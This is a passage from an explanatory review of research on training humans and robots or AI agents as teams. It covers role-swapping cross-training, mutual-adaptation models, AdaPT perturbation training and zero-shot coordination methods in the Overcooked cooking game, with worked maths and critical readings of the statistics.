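Most importantly, the researchers gave every scripted failure a solution, so trying again could work. Calibration training taught people to keep trying when the pilot didn't respond. But when the real artificial pilot stopped interacting, even good messages made no difference. A crew in that position needs to know when to stop trying and needs another way to fly the aircraft.

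## Robots that train with a person: swapping roles and practising variations

The hidden pilot in those experiments followed a script, so only the people on the crew could learn. In two projects from Julie Shah's group at MIT, the robot learned too. Each borrowed a method for training human teams. In the first, the person and the robot swapped roles, and in the second they practised variations of one task.

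### A job as states, actions and rewards

Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, gave 36 people a simple assembly job with an industrial robot called Abbie. The person placed screws in three positions, in any order, and the robot drilled each one. Some people like to place all the screws before any drilling starts, and others want the robot to drill each screw while they place the next. Both ways get the job done, so the robot has to learn which one its partner prefers.

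The robot represents the job as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions made one step at a time. It has four parts:

- The states are the possible situations. Each position can be empty, hold a screw or hold a drilled screw, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.
- The actions are what the robot can do, which is to drill one of the screws or wait.
- The transition probabilities, $T(s,a,s')$, give the chance that state $s$ turns into state $s'$ after the robot takes action $a$.
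- The rewards, $R(s,a)$, give the points the robot earns for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the pair got there. Given the four parts, a computer can calculate the policy that yields the most reward over time.

Nikolaidis and Shah treat the person as the only source of uncertainty in this job, so $T$ models the robot's partner by predicting which screw the person will place next. $R$ represents what the partner wants the robot to do.

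### Learning from both roles

Cross-training alternates between two phases. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills, as they will in the real job. The robot counts what the person does in each state and updates $T$. Suppose the designer's starting guess counts as four earlier observations, two in which the person placed screw B after screw A and two in which they placed C instead. If the person then places B after A in the next three rounds, the robot's estimated probability of B rises from 2/4 to 5/7, or about 71%.

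In the rotation phase, the person drills and the robot places the screws. The robot picks each placement at random according to $T$, so it tends to place screws as that person does. Whenever the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, the algorithm adds a fixed bonus $r$ to the reward for that action:

$$R(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+r$$

Suppose that when one undrilled screw is on the bench, waiting is worth 2 points, drilling is worth 0, and the bonus is 3. If the person drills straight away, the value of drilling rises to 3, which is more than the value of waiting. The computer then recalculates the robot's policy from the new $T$ and $R$, and the next round begins.

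The comparison group never swapped roles. They placed the screws in every round and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Sarsa, a widely used learning algorithm, learned from these ratings. Both groups trained with a virtual robot whose starting policy clearly differed from what the person had said they wanted. Everyone then did the job with the real Abbie.

### What changed

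To measure how similar the two mental models were, the researchers asked each person which screw the robot should drill at each stage of the job. The score was the share of these answers that matched the robot's policy. It averaged 0.96 after cross-training and 0.75 after training by reward. With three screws to drill, that is about one mismatch for every eight people after cross-training and six for every eight after training by reward.

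This seems to be the kind of two-sided measurement that Andrews and colleagues had not found by 2022, though the score covers only the robot's half of the job.

For the other half, Nikolaidis and Shah calculated how uncertain the robot was about the person's next move. They used entropy, as Grimm and colleagues did for drone crews, but applied it to the robot's predictions:

$$H=-\sum_s \mu(s)\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\log T(s,\pi(s),s')$$

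where $\pi(s)$ is the robot action that the person prefers in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of time spent in that state. If the robot thinks B and C are equally likely to come next, the inner sum is 1 bit. If it gives B a 90% chance, the sum is 0.47 bits. Among the 28 people who kept to one preference, entropy fell further in the cross-trained group (p = .04).

This evidence is not quite independent, because the calculation uses only states on the person's preferred path. In *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues describe a participant whose robot never learned to drill early. The pair never reached some of those states, so the robot's predictions for them could not improve, however predictable the person was. Higher entropy in the reward group may partly mean that the robot had not learned its part of the task.

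The cross-trained pairs also worked together more smoothly. All the differences below are statistically significant.

| Measure | Cross-training | Training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling actions on which person and robot matched | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Time both were moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person waited | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot waited | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |

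Joint motion was 71% higher after cross-training. The paper and MIT News report that people's idle time fell by 41%, but the averages above show a 29% fall. The reward group waited 41% longer than the cross-trained group, which is a different comparison. The timings come from 20 people who all wanted the robot to drill one screw while they placed the next. The researchers did not compare how long the job took because that depended largely on each person's preferred method.

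People in the reward group may have been right to trust their robots less, since the robots more often did something other than what the people wanted.

### Who learned, the person or the robot?

Shah told MIT News that swapping roles improves the team because it helps people adapt to the robot and learn what it is likely to do. If so, the benefit would be similar to that of cross-training in human crews. But the robot also got better information, because a demonstration shows which action is right and a "bad" rating shows only that one action was wrong. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, and the cross-training sessions lasted slightly longer.

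An experiment could separate the explanations by pairing people who had trained by reward with a robot already programmed with their preference. If they worked as smoothly as the cross-trained pairs, the robot's learning would be enough to explain the benefit.

The project adapted the robot to each worker on the grounds that similar mental models matter more than accurate ones. The pooled studies of human teams don't support that as a general rule, but it makes sense for this job because there are several good solutions and the pair only has to agree on one.

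### When people depart from what they showed

Cross-training teaches the robot about the states the person has visited. Each run through the job visits at most seven of the 27 states, so someone who always uses the same order leaves most of them without a bonus. If that person later places the screws in another order, the robot may have no useful guidance.

In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) used simulation to test how a policy learned through cross-training performs when people depart from what they demonstrated. They started with the recorded actions of 18 people and gradually raised the chance that a simulated person would place a screw at random. The policy did well when the simulated people repeated the demonstrated actions, and worse the more they deviated.

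Their alternative used an algorithm to sort the people recorded into two types, "safe" people who wanted every screw in place before any drilling and "efficient" people who wanted to alternate the two steps. The algorithm agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. A robot using this model identifies a new partner's type and draws on what everyone of that type did. Random placements did not reduce its score. The comparison favours the newer method somewhat, because it learned from 17 other people as well as the partner's own demonstrations. But a factory could collect such recordings too, and a new worker would then need less training.

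Nikolaidis and colleagues later looked at six of the 36 participants in the 2013 experiment who had switched strategy or been inconsistent. One switched deliberately to see how the robot would respond. Another had placed the screws in the order C, B, A throughout training, then used A, B, C with the real robot without realising it. The robot's entropy rose sharply at that point.

The researchers suggest that a robot could treat such a jump in entropy as a warning and slow down or keep further away from the person. A journal version of the study, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (2015), also discusses using entropy to detect human errors. But entropy can miss a change. When one person switched order early in training, it hardly moved, because the robot had not yet learned enough to predict the person's actions.

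### When the robot knows a better way

A cross-trained robot tries to do what its partner wants, even if another way would work better. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) studied a robot arm that sometimes tries to change its partner's mind. The person uses a joystick to direct the arm towards one of two bottles, and the robot knows that the other is better.

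The robot predicts its partner's behaviour with a bounded-memory adaptation model. "Bounded memory" means that the person judges what the robot is trying to do from its last few moves, not from the whole history. If the person's plan is $m_H$ and the robot appears to be following a different plan $m_R$, then

$$P(\text{switch to } m_R)=\alpha,\qquad P(\text{stay with } m_H)=1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the person's adaptability. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 1 always follows the robot's lead, and someone with an $\alpha$ of 0 never does.

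$\alpha$ is unknown at first, so the robot has to test its partner. Suppose $\alpha$ is either 0.8 or 0.1, and the robot starts by giving each value a probability of 50%. It moves clearly towards the right-hand bottle, and the person keeps pushing left. An adaptable person ($\alpha = 0.8$) would do that 20% of the time and a stubborn one ($\alpha = 0.1$) 90% of the time, so the probability that this partner is adaptable falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. After a second refusal it is about 5%. The robot then goes left, because its reward includes a penalty for every step on which it and the person disagree. If the person had switched at the first move, the probability would have risen to 89%, and the robot would have continued to the right.

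In an experiment with 51 people, this robot performed better than one that always followed the person's preference, and people trusted the two about equally. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), a review of the group's work, describes a third robot that ignored the joystick and always went to the better bottle. It had the highest score by definition, but people trusted it less.

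The model also applies when both partners move the object, such as when a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. If they push in opposite directions with equal force, the table does not move. In the earlier example with two doorways, a robot using this model could test whether a new partner who goes left is willing to go right. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) extends the approach to robots that talk to their partners.

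All of this assumes that the robot is right about which goal is better. If it is wrong, its most adaptable partners will do worst, because they are the most likely to follow it to the worse bottle.

### Practising variations of one task

Swapping roles becomes impractical when the roles are very different or the team is large. In perturbation training, each member keeps their own role and the task changes instead. Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, turned this into a problem that a robot can solve. A person and a robot practise a series of tasks $T_1,\ldots,T_N$, all variants of the first, and then face a task $\Omega$ that neither has seen, with little time to prepare.

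In the main example, a person and a robot fight fires in five neighbouring houses. Each fire has a level from 0 (out) to 3 (large), and level 4 means the house has burned down. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 states, over a hundred times as many as in the drilling job. At each step, the person and the robot each choose a fire to fight, or wait. Working together on one fire lowers it by 2.9 levels on average. If they fight two large fires separately, they lower each by 1.1 levels, or 2.2 in total.

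The best plan depends on the weather, which has two settings:

- Wind lets fires spread to the houses next door. At wind level 6, a large fire has a 70% chance of spreading at each step, and a small one has a 50% chance.
- Dryness makes large fires destroy houses. At dryness level 6, a level-3 fire has a 70% chance of burning its house down at the next step.

The pair loses 10 points for every step, more for every fire still burning and 100 for every house lost. All scores are therefore negative, and the closest to zero is best.

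### Q-learning

The robot learns the game by Q-learning, which builds up a table of values by trial and error. An entry $Q(s,a_H,a_R)$ estimates the total score from state $s$ onwards if the person does $a_H$, the robot does $a_R$, and both act well afterwards. With six possible actions each, the fire game's table has 3,125 × 36 = 112,500 entries. After each step, the robot adjusts one of them:

$$Q(s,a_H,a_R)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a_H,a_R)+\eta\big[r+\gamma\max Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\big]$$

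Here $r$ is the score for that step, $s'$ is the new state, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $\gamma$ would make later points count for less, but it is 1 in this game. Suppose an entry is −100, the step scores −20, and the best entry for the new state is −60. The step's score and the best entry add up to −80. With the learning rate of 0.05 that the researchers used in their computer tests, the entry moves one twentieth of the way from −100 to −80, to −99.

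Learning through such small adjustments takes many games, so the robot practised mostly in simulation. Before each training round with the person, it played 200,000 simulated games in 10 to 50 seconds, while the person answered a questionnaire.

In these simulations, the robot chose the best action for both players, so it practised with an imagined partner who always agreed with it. A round with a real person is only one game among hundreds of thousands, so that person's habits can hardly change the table. Unlike the robot in the drilling job, which learned what its partner was like, this one learned how the fires behave and what an ideal pair would do about them.

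### AdaPT, a library of past lessons

Ordinary Q-learning keeps one table and overwrites it as conditions change. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Perturbation Training or AdaPT, keeps a separate table, or value function, for each practice task. When the new task arrives, the algorithm works through simulated games as follows:

1. It gives every value function in the library a weight of 0.
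2. It chooses one function, $Q_c$, to guide the next game, with probability

$$P(Q_c)=\frac{e^{\tau W_c}}{\sum_{p=1}^{N}e^{\tau W_p}}$$

   where $W_c$ is that function's weight and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that starts at 0.
3. It plays the game, mostly taking the actions that $Q_c$ rates highest and occasionally a random one. After each step, it updates every function in the library, not just $Q_c$.
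4. It sets the weight of $Q_c$ to the average score of all the games that function has guided, and raises $\tau$ a little.
5. After a fixed number of games, it returns the function with the highest weight, and the robot uses that one with the person.

Suppose the library holds functions for calm, windy and dry weather, and five games have raised $\tau$ to 0.05. The calm function guided one game, which scored −200. The windy function guided two games that averaged −180, and the dry function guided two that averaged −150. The exponentials are then $e^{-10}$, $e^{-9}$ and $e^{-7.5}$, so the functions have about a 6%, 17% and 77% chance, respectively, of guiding the sixth game. If the algorithm picks the dry function and scores −120, that function's weight becomes (2 × −150 − 120)/3 = −140.

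At the start, when $\tau$ is 0, the three functions are equally likely to be chosen. Since all scores are negative, an untried function's weight of 0 is higher than the weight of any function already tried, so each is soon tried. By the hundredth game, $\tau$ is 1, and a lead of 10 points makes one function about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as another.

AdaPT grew out of a method called Policy Reuse in Q-Learning, which fills in a new table using old lessons only as guides. AdaPT edits the old tables directly, which saves time if one of them is already nearly right. In the computer tests, AdaPT took 0.575 seconds to run 2,000 games. A version of the older method that also estimated which practice task was most similar took 1.6 to 78 seconds, depending on its settings. AdaPT also scored best on most of the fire tasks.

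### Making and accepting suggestions

The robot's table is based on both players following the same plan, but a real partner may have a different one in mind. The pair therefore talk before every step and take turns speaking first. The first speaker can suggest an action for each player or just announce their own.

When the robot speaks first, it compares the value of the best pair of actions with the value of its own best action averaged over everything the person might do. It makes a suggestion only if the difference exceeds a threshold. For example, if the best pair is worth −80 and the average is −95, the difference is 15. With a threshold of 10, the robot would suggest that both fight the fire in house A. If the average were −85, the difference would be only 5, and the robot would just announce its own choice.

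When the person speaks first and only announces their own action, the robot picks the best action in response. If the person also tells the robot what to do, the robot calculates how much better its best action would be than the one requested, and refuses if the gain exceeds a second threshold. Suppose the person says, "I'll take A, you take C", which is worth −90, and joining the person at A is worth −84. Going to A gains 6, so the robot would go there with a threshold of 5 but accept C with a threshold of 10.

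Lowering the robot's threshold for making suggestions, or for refusing the person's, gives it more control. In simulations, the extra control helped when the person acted at random and made little difference when the person always chose well.

### The fire-fighting experiment

Thirty-six people, split into three groups, each trained with a simulated robot for six rounds. One group had procedural training, in which every round was the base task with no wind or dryness. The other two groups had two rounds of the base task, two with wind at level 6 and two with dryness at level 6. The robot used AdaPT in one of these groups and ordinary Q-learning with a single table in the other.

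All the pairs then took three tests. The first was the base task with different starting fires. The second combined light wind (2) with extreme dryness (9), so a fire left at level 3 was certain to destroy its house at the next step. The third combined extreme wind (9) with slight dryness (2). Before each test, the robot had only about a quarter of a second, enough for 1,500 simulated games.

| Test | AdaPT against procedural training | AdaPT against varied practice with ordinary Q-learning |
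|---|---|---|
| Base task | No significant difference | Better (p = .0037) |
| Wind 2, dryness 9 | Better (p = .0045) | No significant difference |
| Wind 9, dryness 2 | Better on average, not significant | Better (p = .0491) |

AdaPT pairs did as well on the base task as pairs that had practised only that task, and they did better on one of the two new tasks. People in the AdaPT group also agreed more strongly than those with procedural training that their team had adapted well (p = .002). Under the stricter rule applied earlier to the drone crews, six comparisons would each need a p-value below about .008. The two lower values in the table meet this threshold, but .0491 does not.

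Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that human-robot teams can benefit from varied practice, as human teams do. However, the AdaPT pairs differed from the procedurally trained pairs in both their practice and their algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied practice.

| | Ordinary Q-learning | AdaPT |
|---|---|---|
| Same task every round | Tested | Not tested |
| Varied tasks | Tested | Tested |

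AdaPT with only one function in its library is ordinary Q-learning, so the empty cell matters less than it seems. The cleanest test of varied practice compares the two groups in the left-hand column, because their robots used the same algorithm. The researchers report no significance test for that comparison.

On the dry test, varied practice with ordinary Q-learning was not significantly worse than AdaPT, so much of AdaPT's advantage over procedural training may have come from the varied practice. On the base task, the robots with a single table did worse than AdaPT, probably because later lessons had overwritten the first ones. Varied practice may therefore have prepared the robots for new conditions, and the library may have kept them from forgetting the old ones.

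The order of practice complicates this, because every pair with varied practice trained on dryness last, just before a test that included an extremely dry task. In further simulations with other orders, ordinary Q-learning did well only on tasks that resembled its most recent practice, and never did significantly better than AdaPT.

It is also unclear how much the people learned. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that people could not make up for a poor algorithm, since pairs with the same varied practice did worse when the robot used ordinary Q-learning. This shows that the robot's learning matters, but not that the person's varied practice helped. An experimenter could test that by swapping partners before the tests, so that some people with varied practice worked with robots that knew only the base task, and some people who had practised only the base task worked with robots trained on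 variations. The study also did not measure anyone's mental model, so it can't show whether varied practice made the partners' models more similar.

The disturbances also differed from those in the drone experiment that inspired the project, which restricted how crew members could interact. Here the weather changed, but the pair could always talk, and both received approximate information about the wind and dryness. In terms of distribution shift, this experiment varied the environment but kept the partner the same.

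### From simulation to a physical robot

Another 12 people trained in simulation with AdaPT and took the tests with a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. Lights under cups represented the fires, and the partners pressed buttons to put them out. They gave each other instructions aloud, and the experimenter corrected the speech recogniser's mistakes.

These pairs scored slightly better on average than those tested in simulation, though not significantly. That is encouraging, since the training screen had not shown a robot. But the task tested choices between fires, not the ability to move safely around a machine. The study also didn't compare the 12 pairs with a group that had trained with the PR2 or one that had not trained, so the result shows only that the change to a physical robot did no obvious harm.

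### Later work

Later authors have often used the idea of cross-training more loosely. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) proposes training people and software agents together and cites the drilling experiments in support. *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (2023) describes a robotics project in which "cross-training" meant that roboticists explained each robot's abilities to the other participants before an inspection. The paper calls this effective, but nobody took the robot's place. Nikolaidis and Shah had chosen role rotation because studies of human teams linked it more strongly to performance than other forms of cross-training.

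Other research studies how both partners change over repeated encounters. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as two or more parties changing their behaviour or mental models at the same time. *Becoming Team Members* adds a second stage, in which the partners talk about how they have adapted. Such conversations could help with a weakness of the drilling experiment, where a person could switch to a new order without realising it and the robot had no way to tell them.

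A more basic limitation is that a preference learned in one job may be useless in the next. Knowing that someone likes screws drilled one at a time doesn't help a robot predict how they tidy a kitchen. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, criticise most preference-learning methods for this, including those that swap roles. They propose learning what a partner can do instead. If someone can't lift heavy objects, that matters in every job that involves lifting.

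One agent represents its partner as a list of abilities, each present or absent. After a task, it simulates what the pair would have done under each of hundreds of possible lists and favours the lists whose simulations resemble what happened. It then plans the next task around the partner's likely abilities. In simulated household chores, it learned a partner's abilities within a few tasks and adjusted when they changed.

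Real people's abilities were harder to infer, because a person who leaves a knife alone may be unable to use it or may have chosen another job, and people often solved a task differently from the agent's planner. So Tisnikar and colleagues wrote a second version that compares behaviour with many plausible simulations for each list instead of one. It estimated abilities substantially better in 225 recorded rounds of a cooking game, played by 15 people with assigned limits on what they could do. The agent made these estimates after the games were over, so the test doesn't show whether they would help it work with the same person on the next task.

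## Cooperative game agents trained across many kitchens and partners

The drilling and fire-fighting robots trained with the people they later worked with. A company that sells one AI system to thousands of customers can't arrange that, so the system has to cooperate well with partners it never met in training, without any practice together. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination and often test it in a cooking game called Overcooked.

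In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of the game. Two chefs share a small kitchen drawn on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a chef can move one square, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. If both chefs try to enter the same square, neither moves.

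The five standard kitchens pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, a narrow corridor loops around a counter, so chefs going opposite ways block each other. In Forced Coordination, a divider separates the chefs, and neither can deliver a soup alone.

### How self-play settles on a convention

In self-play, an agent trains by cooperating with copies of itself. Suppose two chefs in a ring-shaped kitchen deliver 10 soups if they circle in the same direction and 2 if they keep colliding.

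| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 10 soups | 2 soups |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 2 soups | 10 soups |

If the agent happens to go clockwise early in training, so does its copy, and neither can gain by switching direction alone. A second agent, trained separately, may settle on anticlockwise. Each delivers 10 soups with its own copy, but together they deliver 2. An agent that watched its partner's first few steps and then went the same way could deliver close to 10 with either. Self-play doesn't reward an agent for learning this, because its copy never goes the other way.

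Real agents behave much like this. Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents in Coordination Ring kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), self-play agents in that kitchen averaged 287 points when paired with copies of themselves and 41 when paired with agents from other training runs. In Asymmetric Advantages, where a divider keeps the chefs out of each other's way, they averaged 500 with copies and 499 with agents from other runs.

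One remedy is to prefer strategies that don't depend on an arbitrary choice. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with ten unlabelled levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that both players can single out. Hu and colleagues' algorithm finds it by shuffling the equivalent levers during training, so that the agent can't rely on its partner's arbitrary pick.

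The method needs a list of the game's symmetries, which designers may not have. Agents may also find several equally good solutions, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a rule for breaking such ties consistently.

### Human data, then varied partners

Carroll and colleagues instead recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, trained a program to imitate the players, and then trained an agent to work with that program. In a test with 60 people, this agent outscored the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. But the method required new recordings for every new kitchen.

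In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replaced the recordings with a varied pool of artificial partners. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), they first trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved three versions of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn from these 96 versions. The separately trained agents developed different conventions, and their earlier versions stood in for less skilled players.

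In games with 114 people, FCP agents delivered more soups than self-play agents or agents trained on human data, and people preferred them. When paired with a model that imitates human play, FCP agents trained with both skilled and unskilled partners averaged 10.6 deliveries, while those trained only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7.

A pool of partners can only prepare an agent for the kinds of behaviour found in that pool. FCP's partners all learned from the same scoring rule, whereas people may have preferences of their own. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An FCP agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

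*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that 25 people playing in the Coordination Ring kitchen also differed in their conventions. Its agent, trained with partners chosen to follow different conventions, scored slightly higher with the 25 people than an expert human partner did (p = .045).

Researchers train and test FCP agents in the same kitchen, which prepares the agents for new partners but not for new kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on many kitchens might need more general ways of coordinating, which could make self-play work after all.

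### One partner, many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this idea. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), is self-play in a constantly changing kitchen. A program generates each kitchen as follows:

1. It picks the walls of one of the five standard kitchens at random and removes everything else.
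2. It places an onion pile, a stack of plates, a pot and a delivery point where a chef can reach them, then adds a second set elsewhere.
3. It places the two chefs at random, on opposite sides if there is a divider.
4. It rotates about half the kitchens by 90 degrees.
5. It discards any kitchen whose equipment is laid out as in a kitchen reserved for testing.

This can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The same policy controls both chefs and learns from their joint score as it moves from kitchen to kitchen. Training lasts 3 billion steps, which takes five hours on one graphics processor at the software's top speed. CEC trains a single policy on all the kitchens, whereas AdaPT, the fire-fighting robot's algorithm, kept a separate value function for each practice task.

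The two methods average over different things. If $J$ is the team's expected score, $\pi$ the agent in training, $\pi_i$ a partner from the pool and $e_j$ a generated kitchen, then

$$\text{FCP maximises }\ \mathbb{E}_i\big[J(\pi_i,\pi,e)\big],\qquad \text{CEC maximises }\ \mathbb{E}_j\big[J(\pi,\pi,e_j)\big]$$

Jha and colleagues compared CEC with self-play, FCP and E3T, which trains the agent to predict its partner's moves, some of which are random. These three trained separately in each standard kitchen, also for 3 billion steps, while CEC never trained in those kitchens.

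The first test was a simpler game, in which two agents score by standing on different green squares. Self-play agents from separate training runs often failed to coordinate on who should go where. FCP agents could coordinate with unfamiliar partners but failed when the squares moved. CEC agents scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen.

In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues paired agents from separate runs of the same method. CEC had the highest average across the five standard kitchens, except for a version of CEC with some extra training in the test kitchen. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero every time. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned movements, such as going to the third square from the left, rather than how to cook onions and deliver soup. These results show that an agent needs to train in some variety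 of kitchens to handle a new one, but we can tell little from them about how much variety it needs, because the agents that scored zero had none.

Eighty people then played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, a kitchen where chefs do best by passing onions over a central counter. CEC outscored FCP (p < .001) even though FCP had trained in those kitchens. E3T, which had also trained there, scored higher still. But people rated CEC agents as more adaptable, more enjoyable and less frustrating than the other agents, and collided with CEC agents less often.

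### General norms or better conventions?

An agent that works in a single kitchen can rely on a fixed route, but one whose kitchen changes every game needs habits that are useful almost anywhere, such as going to whichever pot needs an onion and keeping out of the partner's way. Those habits also help with a new partner, who may well block the agent's usual route. Jha and colleagues suggest that this is why varied kitchens improved coordination with unfamiliar partners. In Counter Circuit, for example, their self-play agents tended to follow one loop and use one pot, while CEC agents spread out and visited both pots.

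The low collision rate fits this explanation but is ambiguous evidence for it. An agent that keeps stepping aside will collide less but may also cook less, which could be why people liked CEC agents more than their scores would suggest. To test the explanation, researchers could give a self-play agent a simple rule for yielding and see how much of the difference disappears.

A convention can also be both general and arbitrary. "Pass on the right" works in every corridor, but only with a partner who does the same, so varying the corridors would never correct it. CEC should therefore reduce the problem without removing it. When Kang and colleagues reran the methods, pairing an agent with one from another training run instead of a copy of itself lowered CEC's score in Coordination Ring by 14% (from 203 to 175) and self-play's by 86%. In Counter Circuit, CEC's score fell by 37% and self-play's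 by 80%.

### Harder kitchens and blocked routes

Jha and colleagues drew their kitchens at random. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, March 2025) describes a program that instead gives the agent more practice with the partners and kitchens on which it does worst. The partners are earlier versions of the agent. For each partner, the program keeps a list of the kitchens in which the pair scored lowest, up to 1,000 out of 6,000.

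Earlier methods for competitive games selected for regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. Selecting for low scores worked better in every kitchen tested by You and colleagues, perhaps because the maximum is unknown and the program can only estimate regret roughly. Low scores are still a cruder guide to how much an agent has to learn. If an agent scores 90 in a cramped kitchen where the maximum is 100, and 120 in a kitchen where the maximum is 200, its score is lower in the first, but it has more to learn in the second.

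Twenty people played with the agent in five kitchens that it had never seen. It outscored agents trained with three other ways of choosing kitchens, including random choice, in all but the hardest kitchen. You et al. acknowledge that choosing the combinations with the lowest scores can select ones that are too hard to learn from. Because every agent trained on varied kitchens, the experiment compares ways of choosing those kitchens but can't show how much the variety itself helps.

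In May 2026, Kang and colleagues instead kept the kitchen fixed. Their method, state blocking, trains partners that lose points for coming near a chosen situation, such as standing in the lower corridor with an onion. A partner that avoids the lower corridor has to find another route, as if a wall blocked it. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, without being told what each partner is avoiding.

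Some situations are bad choices for blocking. A partner that can't go near the plates can't deliver soup, and an agent learns little from working with it. The program therefore estimates how much blocking situation $s$ would lower the team's expected score, $\Delta V(s)$, and chooses situations with probability

$$P(s)\propto e^{-\beta\,\Delta V(s)}$$

where $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first, every situation is equally likely. By the end, one that costs 0.5 points is about 12 times as likely as one that costs 3.

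The table below shows average scores with partners from other training runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | CEC | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

State blocking also did best in all five standard kitchens in tests with 40 people. It had the fewest collisions per delivery, a fairer measure than total collisions because an agent can't improve it by staying idle. In Counter Circuit, its score fell from 168 to 38 when the agent trained without the blocked partners.

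However, the agent trained in the same kitchens where the researchers tested it, and they tuned its settings for each one, so the result only covers new partners, not new kitchens. FCP beat CEC in three of these four kitchens, but CEC had the higher average in Jha and colleagues' experiment. The two research groups trained FCP for very different lengths of time, so we can't tell from either ranking whether varied partners or varied kitchens better prepare an agent to work with strangers.

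### Varying both

Jha and colleagues also tried combining CEC with E3T's noisy partners, which act at random half the time. The average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suggest that the extra noise requires a larger network and longer training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work in two stages:

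1. They trained a set of partners separately by self-play across generated kitchens, as in CEC. They kept early, middle and late versions of six of them, as in FCP.
2. They trained a new agent with these fixed partners, again across generated kitchens.

The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. If its partner is holding an onion next to a pot, the agent can predict the pot's contents only by predicting what the partner will do. This encourages it to learn about partners as well as kitchens.

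Zhang and colleagues first compared the methods in a small foraging game, in which two agents score by meeting at one of two goals. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and FCP failed when the goals were in new positions. CEC handled new positions but did worse with new partners, which supports the worry that training on varied layouts leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. CEC scored about half as much as the combined method when both the partners and the goal positions were new.

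The researchers then had 73 people play one short game with each of six agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The combined agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including CEC, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. The combined agent and CEC had not trained in the test kitchen, unlike the other four agents.

The following table separates the evidence by what was new in the test. "Foraging" marks results from the small game with simulated partners.

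| What training varied | New partner | New layout | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (self-play) | Fell from 287 to 41 points in Coordination Ring | Failed (foraging) | Failed (foraging) |
| Partners (FCP) | Beat self-play with 114 people | Failed (foraging) | Scored 0 in 100 generated kitchens |
| Partners (state blocking) | Best of seven methods with 40 people | Not tested | Not tested |
| Layouts (CEC) | Scored lower than with familiar partners (foraging) | Did well (foraging) | Beat FCP with 80 people |
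| Both (automatic curriculum) | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Best of four methods with 20 people, except in the hardest kitchen |
| Both (combined method) | Did well (foraging) | Did well (foraging) | Best of six methods with 73 people |

Training with varied partners helped agents work with new partners but did not help them in a new kitchen layout. Agents trained in varied layouts did better in new layouts and, less reliably, with new partners.

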